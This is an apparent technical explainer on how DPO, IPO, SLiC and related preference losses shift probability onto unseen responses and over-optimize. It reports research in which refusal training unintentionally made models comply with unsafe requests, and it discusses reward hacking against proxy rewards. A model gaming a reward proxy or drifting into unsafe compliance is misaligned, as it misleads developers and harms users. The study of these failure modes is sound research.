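A margin is the difference between two changes in log-probability, so it can grow while the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely. Because probabilities add up to one, any probability these two responses lose goes to other responses. The logistic, hinge and squared losses don't depend on which responses gain it.

### Three responses and one gap

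Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is chosen, B is rejected, and C doesn't appear in the data. The reference model gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Each row below describes a model with a log-ratio gap of exactly 5 nats, which makes A 148 times as likely as B.

| Model | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C unchanged | 79.5% | 0.5% | 20.0% | 0.52 |
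| Smallest possible KL | 67.1% | 0.5% | 32.4% | 0.48 |
| A unchanged | 40.0% | 0.3% | 59.7% | 0.64 |
| Nearly everything on C | 1.0% | 0.007% | 99.0% | 1.55 |

At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.47 and the hinge loss is 0.5 in every row. At τ = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero in every row, including the last, where the model almost always gives a response that no annotator has seen. Some gain for C is not in itself a failure, since C gains 12 points even in the model closest to the reference.

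### Changes that leave every margin alone

Rafailov and colleagues state the problem in general form. Treat log π − log π_ref as a long vector with one entry for every possible response to every prompt. Each preference pair then corresponds to a vector q with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 elsewhere, and the total loss is

Σ f(β q · (log π − log π_ref)).

A change v to the log-probabilities leaves every margin the same if q · v = 0 for every pair. These changes make up the null space of the matrix whose rows are the vectors q. The null space is very large because there are far more possible responses than pairs.

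Their proposition is that, under two conditions, the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen responses. First, every prompt must have some response that is absent from the data, which is nearly always true. Second, the null space must contain a nonzero change that involves only responses in the data. They prove this by starting from a minimum and applying such a change so that at least one response in the data loses probability. They then give the freed probability to an unseen response, which leaves the loss the same because no pair contains that response.

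Rafailov and colleagues consider the second condition harder to meet, and they use conflicting labels to meet it. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, any model that gives A and B equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, however much probability it gives to a third response, C. But every dataset of pairs meets the condition, because lowering the log-probabilities of all the listed responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves their differences unchanged. The proposition applies more directly to the hinge and squared losses than to DPO, which has no finite minimum unless labels conflict.

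The proposition shows that bad solutions exist, but gradient descent might still avoid them. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a small tree, where a recurrent network picks one of three actions at each of three steps and so can produce 27 sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of these sequences, then fine-tuned it on a single preference between two of those. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, as expected if many solutions have the same loss.

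The trend was similar for β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which give the capped losses targets of 100, 10 and 2 nats. With only one pair, SLiC's hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches its target, so any shift under SLiC must have happened before that point, except for any caused by leftover momentum in the optimizer.

In these small problems, the probability that leaves the pair is large enough to matter, but for real text it isn't. The two responses in the first section's example had log-probabilities of −40 and −36, so together they held about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the total probability, and removing both would free almost nothing. The danger is that the parameter changes that make them less likely also change the relative probabilities of all the other responses.

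### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses "likelihood displacement" to mean a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Earlier work had attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training pairs. Razin and colleagues removed all three by training on one prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs.

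| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |

In the first row, the model only switched to other spellings of the chosen answer. In the last row, training it to prefer "No" to "Never" made it output "Yes". IPO gave similar results, as did models without the initial fine-tuning.

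To compute probabilities, a language model turns the prompt into a vector h, the hidden representation, and scores each token by the inner product of h with that token's vector W. To widen the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens' scores, gradient descent moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. This also changes every other token's score according to how well its vector aligns with that difference.

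Training on one pair can raise the score of a response outside it, as an invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 0.5). A step equal to this difference lowers the score of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Never" by 0.49, so the gap widens by 0.29 as intended. But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2, because the negative meaning shared by "No" and "Never" cancels out of the difference, and what remains points slightly away from both.

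Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if h is fixed and only the token vectors are trained, the chosen token in this setting never loses probability, so displacement requires the representations to change.

For longer responses, it also depends on the hidden representations along the way. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the chosen response and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

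H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement for such pairs. To test this, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm by score, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained probability in the lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

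### Training a model to refuse and getting compliance

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two instruction-tuned models refuse more unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, the model generated two responses. A judge model classified each as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred response.

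DPO lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. The training contained no examples that rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety.

The models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. Widening the gap between two refusals lowered the probability of both, and the models began to comply. Choosing the preferred response at random in these pairs gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences between refusals weren't responsible. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also lowered the refusal rate.

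Razin and colleagues counted refusals among generated responses, which is stronger evidence of harm than a falling log-probability would be. But this evidence covers only one kind of task, and they don't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic. DPO has improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that displacement is often benign in them.

### What a cap changes

Razin and colleagues' analysis covers any convex loss of the log-probability gap that is decreasing at the start of training, including DPO, IPO and the reference-corrected hinge. In their formula for how the chosen response's log-probability changes when training on a single pair, the loss appears only as a positive factor multiplying everything else. The choice of loss therefore affects how fast the log-probability moves but not whether it rises or falls.

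For a single pair, all the losses share the direction ∇ρ, so small steps of plain gradient descent take the models along the same path for as long as each loss pushes the gap upward. When DPO reaches a gap of 5 nats, it has displaced exactly as much probability as a hinge loss with a 5-nat target has when it stops, but DPO then continues along the path.

A cap limits how long a pair's own updates drive the drift. This can matter a great deal, since the clean DPO runs of Xu and colleagues reached gaps of hundreds of nats while IPO's stayed in single digits. But a cap doesn't improve the path the model takes to the target gap, and a pair of near-identical refusals may cause harm within the first few nats. A cap also doesn't counteract updates for other pairs that lower the log-probabilities of both responses equally. If each loses 30 nats, the gap stays the same, so even IPO's penalty on overshoot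 doesn't change.

With many pairs, the losses also distribute their updates differently across the pairs, so training follows different paths. Only experiments can show whether capped losses then displace less probability at the same ranking accuracy. Yan and colleagues say that IPO and SLiC ease the problem and credit this for better mathematics scores, but DPO did better than both at writing poems. Task scores can't settle the question. A fair test would stop training with each loss at the same held-out accuracy, then compare the chosen responses' log-probabilities and the quality of newly sampled responses.

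### Exactly on target, with unbounded divergence

A loss with a finite target does not guarantee a finite KL divergence. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference model assigns two responses a probability of ½ each and a third response zero. Even if IPO trains on unlimited labels for the first two and reaches the exact minimum of its loss, the KL divergence can still be infinite.

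That minimum fixes only the ratio between the first two probabilities. (The proof puts the log of this ratio at p/β, where p is the first response's win probability. Averaging over both orders of the pair gives (p − ½)/β, but the argument holds for any fixed value.) The model can scale both probabilities down by the same factor and move the remainder to the third response. Since the reference gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is then infinite.

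DPO can fail in the same way even if its implicit reward is nearly perfect on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues lower the implicit reward of both covered responses by a small amount e, which multiplies their probabilities by exp(−e/β). With β = 0.1 and e = 0.01, about 10% of the probability moves to the uncovered response.

A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so its divergence would be finite, but it could still be very large. A model that always gave a response with a reference log-probability of −200 would have a KL divergence of 200 nats. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO has the same weakness. The shortfall is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward and C is the largest factor by which any candidate model can raise a response's probability over the reference. For whole responses,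 C can be extremely large.

RLHF avoids this failure because it measures the KL penalty on responses that the model generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal model's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. This bound depends on bounded rewards and a penalty that applies to every response, and a target margin on the training pairs provides neither.

### When the unseen response is better

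Sometimes a developer wants probability to drift toward responses outside the training pairs. Song and colleagues describe three responses with feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and only the first two appear in the data. Their conclusion requires reward weights of (1, 10), although the paper prints them as (10, 1), which would make the unseen third response the worst. With (1, 10), the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so annotators prefer the second response to the first 99% of the time. A model that learns these weights correctly can infer that the third response is better still. At β = 1 and with a uniform reference, the optimal model gives the third response a probability of 98.9%, and both training responses lose probability.

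In a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of typical chosen responses and raised that of the best response, which wasn't in the data. When the responses shared no features, DPO still raised the average probability of unseen responses, but it had no information about which were good. Whether this drift favors good responses depends on how well the model generalizes from the pairs.

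Chosen responses can also lose probability without anything having gone wrong. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if those responses then resemble samples from the reference, their average log-ratio is about −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This can't be positive, so any movement away from the reference lowers it. In their summarization runs, win rates first rose and then fell as this average dropped. Song and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that samples from the reference resemble both responses in a pair. In that case the average over the whole pair must fall, but the chosen response could still gain probability.

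### Anchoring the chosen response

An added likelihood term changes the loss to

L_DPO − α log π(y_w|x).

With an added term that raises the chosen response's log-probability, the loss increases when the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall. In the original SLiC algorithm, such a term keeps raising the chosen response's log-probability after the hinge loss reaches zero.

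In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals. Refusal rates rose further when Razin and colleagues instead filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when they kept more.

Choosing α is difficult. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) points out that DPO's push on the chosen response is at most β and fades as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's push stays at α. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term is at least ten times as strong from the beginning. Cho, Oh and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under plain DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. With the added term, the chosen responses approached a probability of 100%,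 and the model moved far from the reference.

Yan and colleagues propose a milder change that gives the two responses separate values of β. With 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, lowering both responses' log-probabilities by 50 nats reduces the margin by 1, so the loss penalizes lowering them together. Reducing the rejected response's β much further made poems worse.

### Bounded-DPO

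Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Where the DPO loss has π(y_l|x), it uses the mixture

λ π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l|x),

with λ between 0 and 1. The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability. At λ = 0.5, pushing the rejected response all the way to zero therefore adds only 0.69 nats to the gap. Any further widening has to come from the chosen response.

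The same fact limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. Training starts with a margin of zero, so if the loss on a pair only falls, the margin stays at or above zero. The chosen response then keeps at least as large a share of its reference probability as the mixture does, and that share is at least 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response therefore keeps at least half its reference probability.

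The proof covers a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, and the floor for that pair then no longer holds. The method also doesn't set a target. Its loss on one pair is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 100%, so it replaces one extreme solution with another that developers may prefer. When a long response has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, a floor on that probability does little to determine what the model usually generates.

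The results are encouraging but limited. After training on UltraFeedback, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's total score on IFEval was 27.2 with Bounded-DPO, 26.0 with DPO and a likelihood term, 25.7 with SLiC and 25.3 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO and 72.7 with DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. They compared the log-probabilities of Bounded-DPO and the likelihood-anchored methods with DPO's, but they report only the benchmark score for SLiC.

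### Pairs and penalties from the model's own responses

Yan and colleagues argue for on-policy pairs, in which the model being trained generates both responses. Such responses start out more likely, so the rejected one's probability takes longer to approach zero. In a toy model with ten responses, using on-policy pairs raised the peak probability of the best response to about 0.6 and limited how much probability shifted to unseen responses.

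They then compared four sources of mathematics pairs for two Baichuan2 models. The scores are the percentages of answers that GPT-4 judged correct in both reasoning and result.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solution | Baichuan2 | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 28.3 | 44.5 |
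| Dataset solution | Qwen | 26.8 | 46.6 |

On-policy pairs worked best for both models, but the 33B model did nearly as well with entirely off-policy pairs. The 13B model gained more, but it trained on the 33B model's responses, so its pairs were only approximately on-policy. Yan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the two models shared training data.

The refusal experiment also used on-policy pairs, so this remedy may not be enough on its own. When a model samples two responses to the same prompt, they are often similar, and similarity drives displacement. Sampling more candidates and pairing ones that clearly differ would address both concerns.

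HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on the existing pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the model, which need no labels. The penalty applies directly to whatever the model has started to generate, unlike an anchor on the chosen response. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, adding the penalty lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44% to 51%, averaged over three runs. Generating the samples lengthened training from one or two hours to four or five.

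## Do bounded margins reduce reward over-optimization?

The reward model in RLHF is only a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. As the language model moved away from the reference model, its gold score rose and then declined.

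DPO, IPO and SLiC have no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to compare with true quality. Rafailov and colleagues instead measure how the model's win rate, as scored by an outside judge, changes as its KL divergence from the reference model grows. A model is over-optimized if further divergence lowers its win rate.

By this measure, a bounded margin could keep the model at a smaller divergence or produce better responses at the same divergence. Better responses at the same divergence would be a stronger reason to change the loss, because raising β or stopping early can also keep DPO at a small divergence.

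### Hacking without a proxy

One cause of over-optimization is that the loss leaves open which unseen responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues add an explanation at the level of single tokens. If DPO's implicit reward is spread over tokens, the value of a partial response depends on how well it could continue:

value = β log Σ π_ref(token) · exp(value after that token / β).

This is a soft average over all possible next tokens, including those that never follow this text in the data. It approaches the maximum value as β shrinks. Suppose the reference model considers two tokens equally likely, and their values are 0 and 1. The soft average is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. If the value of 1 is a mistake, a small β passes almost all of the mistake back to earlier tokens. Reinforcement learning on fixed data has the same problem. This problem could explain how an implicit reward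 can fit the preference pairs well while the model generates poor text.

### Three losses and three model sizes

The main experiment is the summarization test from the first section, which applied all three losses to Pythia models of three sizes. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on summaries, then trained it for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

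With DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately, whichever loss it used. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β and seemed less prone to over-optimization. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO's win rate showed little or no decline.

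SLiC's result counts against the idea that bounding the margin is enough to reduce over-optimization. Its hinge loss also stops increasing the margin once it reaches a target, so if a bound were enough, SLiC should have behaved more like IPO than like DPO.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between individual runs could easily be noise. The hump is better supported because it recurs across many runs. Rafailov and colleagues also found it with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH dataset. They didn't include IPO in that check, so the evidence for IPO's advantage comes only from the Pythia summarization runs.

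They fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

R(d) = d(α − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Here α and b are fitted constants, and b is unrelated to β. If R is the gain over the reference model, it peaks at d = exp(α/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a gain that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d.

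At loose settings (small β), most runs did best within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, win rates fell while KL divergence continued to rise. The models had seen each pair at most once, so repeated exposure can't explain the decline. The learning rate is another possible cause. It increased gradually over the first 150 steps, which at 128 pairs per step is about a fifth of the epoch, so quality peaked around the time the learning rate reached its full value.

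A developer can't find the peak by watching the usual training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found a weak link between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate, and no strong relationship between training loss and win rate.

### Length exploitation

Preference data often favour longer responses, and DPO can amplify that tendency. To measure how much length explained the implicit reward, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses from each trained model and regressed their log-ratios, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], on their lengths. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features.

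If so, tightening the margin could make length a larger part of what the model learns. But the regression measures a share of the variation, and at a small KL budget there is little variation to explain. Part of the correlation also arises because a response's log-ratio is a sum over tokens. On a model's own samples, this sum tends to grow with length even if the model drifts by the same amount on every token and has no preference for long responses.

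Penalizing length didn't solve the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its win rates were higher after adjusting for length, but the hump remained and may have become worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected model did worse than ordinary DPO.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that length-regularized DPO over-optimized at β = 0.01. On dialogue, length regularization raised the win rate from 81.8% to 83.9% when a trained reward model was the judge, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% when GPT-4 was.

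### When the curves overlap

Tang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of six losses, again on summarization. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used it both to relabel the dataset and to judge the fine-tuned models. A decline in quality therefore couldn't come from disagreement between the labeler and the judge, as it could when GPT-4 judged models trained on human labels.

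The fine-tuned models were small, with fewer than a billion parameters. Tang and colleagues trained them for 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate and evaluated them every 2,000 steps. If each step used 32 pairs, the batch size they give for related runs, training would have made about seven passes over a dataset of 92,000 pairs. Each evaluation compared the model with one trained online using the judge.

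Quality rose and then fell with all six losses. When Tang and colleagues pooled the checkpoints from every β, the curves of quality against KL divergence looked much the same for all the losses, including the unbounded ones, with similar peaks at similar divergences.

The squared and truncated quadratic losses reached their peaks near β = 1, and the others mostly near 10. This difference is approximate, since the paper elsewhere gives about 1 as the best overall value for the logistic loss. At a large fixed β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses gave the lowest KL divergence, the hinge loss was in the middle, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses gave the highest. At a small β, the losses hardly differed.

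The truncated quadratic loss and the squared loss both kept the divergence low, even though the truncated loss doesn't penalize overshoot. Their gradients shrink steadily as the margin approaches the target, whereas the hinge loss's gradient stays at full strength until the margin reaches it. This may also be why SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, resembled DPO in the Pythia experiment.

Tang and colleagues then trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries. The choice of β affected the results more than the choice of loss. Nearly every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the losses' best results were similar. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, the losses performed about equally well.

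### Equal beta and equal divergence

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because IPO's advantage in the Pythia runs appeared mainly when methods were compared at equal β, while Tang and colleagues' curves overlapped when compared at equal KL divergence.

Suppose DPO and IPO share one curve that follows the fitted formula and peaks at 9 nats. Suppose also that at some β, DPO ends training at 36 nats and IPO at 16. DPO would then keep 61% of the peak gain and IPO 95%. A chart of quality against β would show a large advantage for IPO, but that advantage would disappear if DPO's β were raised until DPO also ended at 16 nats.

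Some difference of this kind is expected because, near the reference model, IPO at a given β restrains the model about as much as DPO does at twice that β. The IPO curve at 6.9 billion parameters could therefore be flat because those runs never went far past their peak.

IPO's advantage at equal β still helps a developer who can do only a few training runs, because a poorly chosen β does less damage. The advantage is less reliable at small β, where over-optimization is worst. At β = 0.01 the target is 100 nats, so many pairs may never reach it. The squared penalty that restrains the model also becomes a poor substitute for the KL divergence once the model has moved far from the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradients of the two in a problem with four possible responses. The gradients pointed in similar directions at large β, but they agreed much less as β shrank and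 could point in opposing directions at the smallest values.

The overlapping curves from Tang and colleagues don't rule out an advantage for IPO at equal divergence on larger models, since IPO looked best on a model about ten times as large as any they fine-tuned. Testing this would require sweeping β for both losses on a large model, with enough prompts to detect a difference of a few points.

A method that changes more than the shape of the loss can move the curve. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts β separately for each pair. The method uses the current and reference models' outputs to estimate whether a slightly smaller β would separate the two responses more clearly, then lowers or raises β accordingly. On Anthropic's HH data, it used KL divergence more efficiently than TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the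 reference model with the current one.

### Moving the target

If a bound only determines where on the curve training ends, then quality should rise and then fall as the target increases. *RePO* (2025) describes a hinge-type loss that ignores pairs whose margin has passed a target, and tests six targets from 0 to 1 on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B models. With a high target, almost every pair stayed in training and the average margin kept growing. Quality peaked at an intermediate target for both models.

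The paper presents the whole pattern as over-optimization, but the low-target side looks more like undertraining, because a target that is too low removes most pairs before the model has learned much from them. The results are also plotted against average margin instead of KL divergence, so they don't show whether the hinge loss gives better quality at a given divergence. They do show that quality rises and then falls with a saturating loss too, and that the target needs tuning.

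Adding a target shift to a logistic loss can worsen over-optimization, because the shift strengthens the push toward a larger margin without ever stopping it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested SimPO with several shifts on Pythia 1B and the same kind of Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, larger shifts worsened over-optimization. At a lower learning rate, SimPO did much better, and a suitable shift helped. These results fit Meng and colleagues' explanation that SimPO stays near its starting model partly because of its small learning rate.

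### Chi-squared preference optimization

Changing the shape of the loss leaves the KL penalty in place, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so a response that is 1,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference adds only 6.9 nats when the policy samples it. The chi-squared divergence averages z itself, apart from constants, so the same response adds 1,000.

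The average of z also measures how well the data cover the model's current responses. If the model often gives responses that were rare under the reference, few comparisons involved them, so their estimated rewards are unreliable. A penalty on z therefore limits how far the model shifts toward responses with little data.

The table compares the two kinds of penalty in an invented case where one response has an estimated reward of 1 and all others have 0. It shows that response's probability under the optimal model when its probability under the reference model is 0.1% or 30%. The last row combines the chi-squared and KL penalties, as Huang and colleagues do.

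| Penalty | Rare response (0.1%) | Common response (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 96% | 99.99% |
| KL, β = 0.46 | 0.9% | 79% |
| Chi-squared and KL, β = 0.1 | 0.9% | 99.7% |

If the rare response's reward is an error, the KL penalty at β = 0.1 is too weak to keep that error from dominating the model's outputs. Raising β prevents this but also limits how much the model can favor the common response, whose reward is probably well estimated. The combined penalty limits the rare response with little effect on the common one.

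Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) builds this penalty into DPO by replacing log z with z + log z:

−log σ( clip[ β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ] ).

Here z_w and z_l are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The clip keeps the modified margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

The clip makes χPO a bounded loss too. A pair stops producing a gradient once its modified margin passes 2R, and a pair ranked wrongly by more than 2R produces none either. Near the reference model, where z is close to 1, the new term doubles the effect of a change in log z, so χPO starts out like DPO with twice the β. When a response has become far more likely, z is much larger than log z. At β = 0.1, if the rejected response's probability doesn't change, the chosen response must become about 18 times as likely to reach a modified margin of 2. In DPO, it would have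 to become about 485 million times as likely to reach the same margin.

The extra term does little to stop the model from suppressing responses. When z is close to zero, z + log z is nearly equal to log z, so χPO can still widen the margin by making the rejected response extremely unlikely. If both responses have already lost most of their probability, χPO has little more control than DPO over where that probability went.

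Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's expected reward falls short of any comparison model's by at most roughly

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

In this bound, V is the allowed range of the modified margin, n the number of pairs, |Π| the number of candidate models and δ the chance that the bound fails. C is the average of z over the comparison model's responses. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest such average among all candidate models, so one badly covered candidate can make them useless. χPO can compete with any model that the data cover well, whatever other candidates exist. But the best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know.

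The guarantee is hard to use for long responses. C is at least the exponential of the comparison model's KL divergence from the reference, so a model 20 nats away has a C of at least 485 million. With 100,000 pairs, the bound can be informative only for models much closer than 11.5 nats.

Nguyen and colleagues tested χPO on summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, using a gold reward model for both labels and evaluation. At β = 0.01, χPO did not over-optimize, but DPO, DPO with a likelihood term and length-regularized DPO all did, peaking after 30 to 40% of the data. The failure of the likelihood term agrees with a proof by Huang and colleagues that adding it isn't enough to prevent over-optimization unless the class of models is convex, a condition language models don't meet.

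χPO avoided a late decline in one setting, but its results on general benchmarks at ordinary settings were mixed. After training on UltraFeedback, it had the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the five methods, at 6.9% against 5.8% for DPO, but the lowest MT-Bench score, at 5.09 against 5.39.

IS-DPO, the method Nguyen and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by z_w · z_l, with a ceiling on the product. Here z_w and z_l are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, each divided by the reference model's. If training has lowered both log-probabilities by 5 nats, the weight is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further influence. A cap on the margin would not respond to this drop, because the margin stays the same when both log-probabilities fall equally.

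In the low-β runs, IS-DPO's KL divergence from the reference leveled off at about 30 nats, and it didn't over-optimize. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference than the other methods and still had the highest win rate. It also slightly outperformed DPO on both UltraFeedback benchmarks.

### How much divergence the data can support

The location of the peak should depend on the amount of preference data, since more comparisons make for a more accurate reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes both quantities. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

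σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt.

The K term in the minimum arises because the best of k random draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log k), and always choosing the best of k produces a divergence of about log k nats. The other term comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some method comes within a constant factor of the limit.

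The useful KL budget therefore grows like log(pM). With p = 1, it is about 12.2 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million. Doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons adds only 0.7 nats and raises the largest possible gain by about 3%. Divergence beyond the budget brings no benefit in this model, and it can be harmful if the proxy is imperfect.

The logarithmic growth is more useful than these numbers, which aren't a safe limit for real training. IS-DPO's runs ended near 30 nats without a decline, well above what the formula allows for a dataset of ordinary size. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but a language model generalizes between similar responses. Some of a trained model's divergence also comes from changes in wording that hardly affect quality.

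To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxy models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They generated up to 8,192 responses per prompt, picked the one each proxy scored highest, and found the number of candidates at which the gold reward peaked. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results clearly show diminishing returns but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M for this proxy, although √(log M) fit better for larger proxies.

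These fits describe the height of the peak, so they support the advice about the KL budget only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses without training a language model, and they leave policy training for future work. All of their proxies used the logistic loss.

The result shows a problem with using a fixed target in a bounded loss. The target gap for each pair is 1/β regardless of the number of pairs, although that number affects how much KL divergence the data can support. The target also doesn't determine the KL divergence, so a developer who wants to stay within a KL budget has to measure the divergence on generated responses.

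### Margins in explicit reward models

RLHF's separate reward models normally learn from the same logistic loss, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most have no other regularization. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its reward-model loss was

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m ),

where m was larger when annotators rated the chosen response as much better. Although the term is called a margin, it is a target shift, so it sets no upper limit on the reward gap.

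In the RLHF solution, a reward gap of Δ leads to a log-ratio gap of Δ/β, so a shift that widens reward gaps will likely affect later reinforcement learning. If annotators split 90 to 10 on a pair, a shift of 1 makes the optimal language model at β = 0.1 separate the responses by 31 nats instead of 22. Widening gaps throughout the data acts much like lowering β, so it weakens the KL penalty unless the developer adjusts β or rescales the rewards.

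Some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards automatically. GRPO, a widely used one, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Its original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any uniform scaling of the rewards. A margin term then affects only the relative sizes of reward gaps and which responses rank highest.

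A hinge or squared loss would limit the reward gaps on the training pairs, but reinforcement learning searches for high rewards among new responses, where that limit doesn't apply. Bounding every score the reward model can output is safer because it also limits the optimal model's KL divergence. Even then, the highest-scoring responses may be bad.

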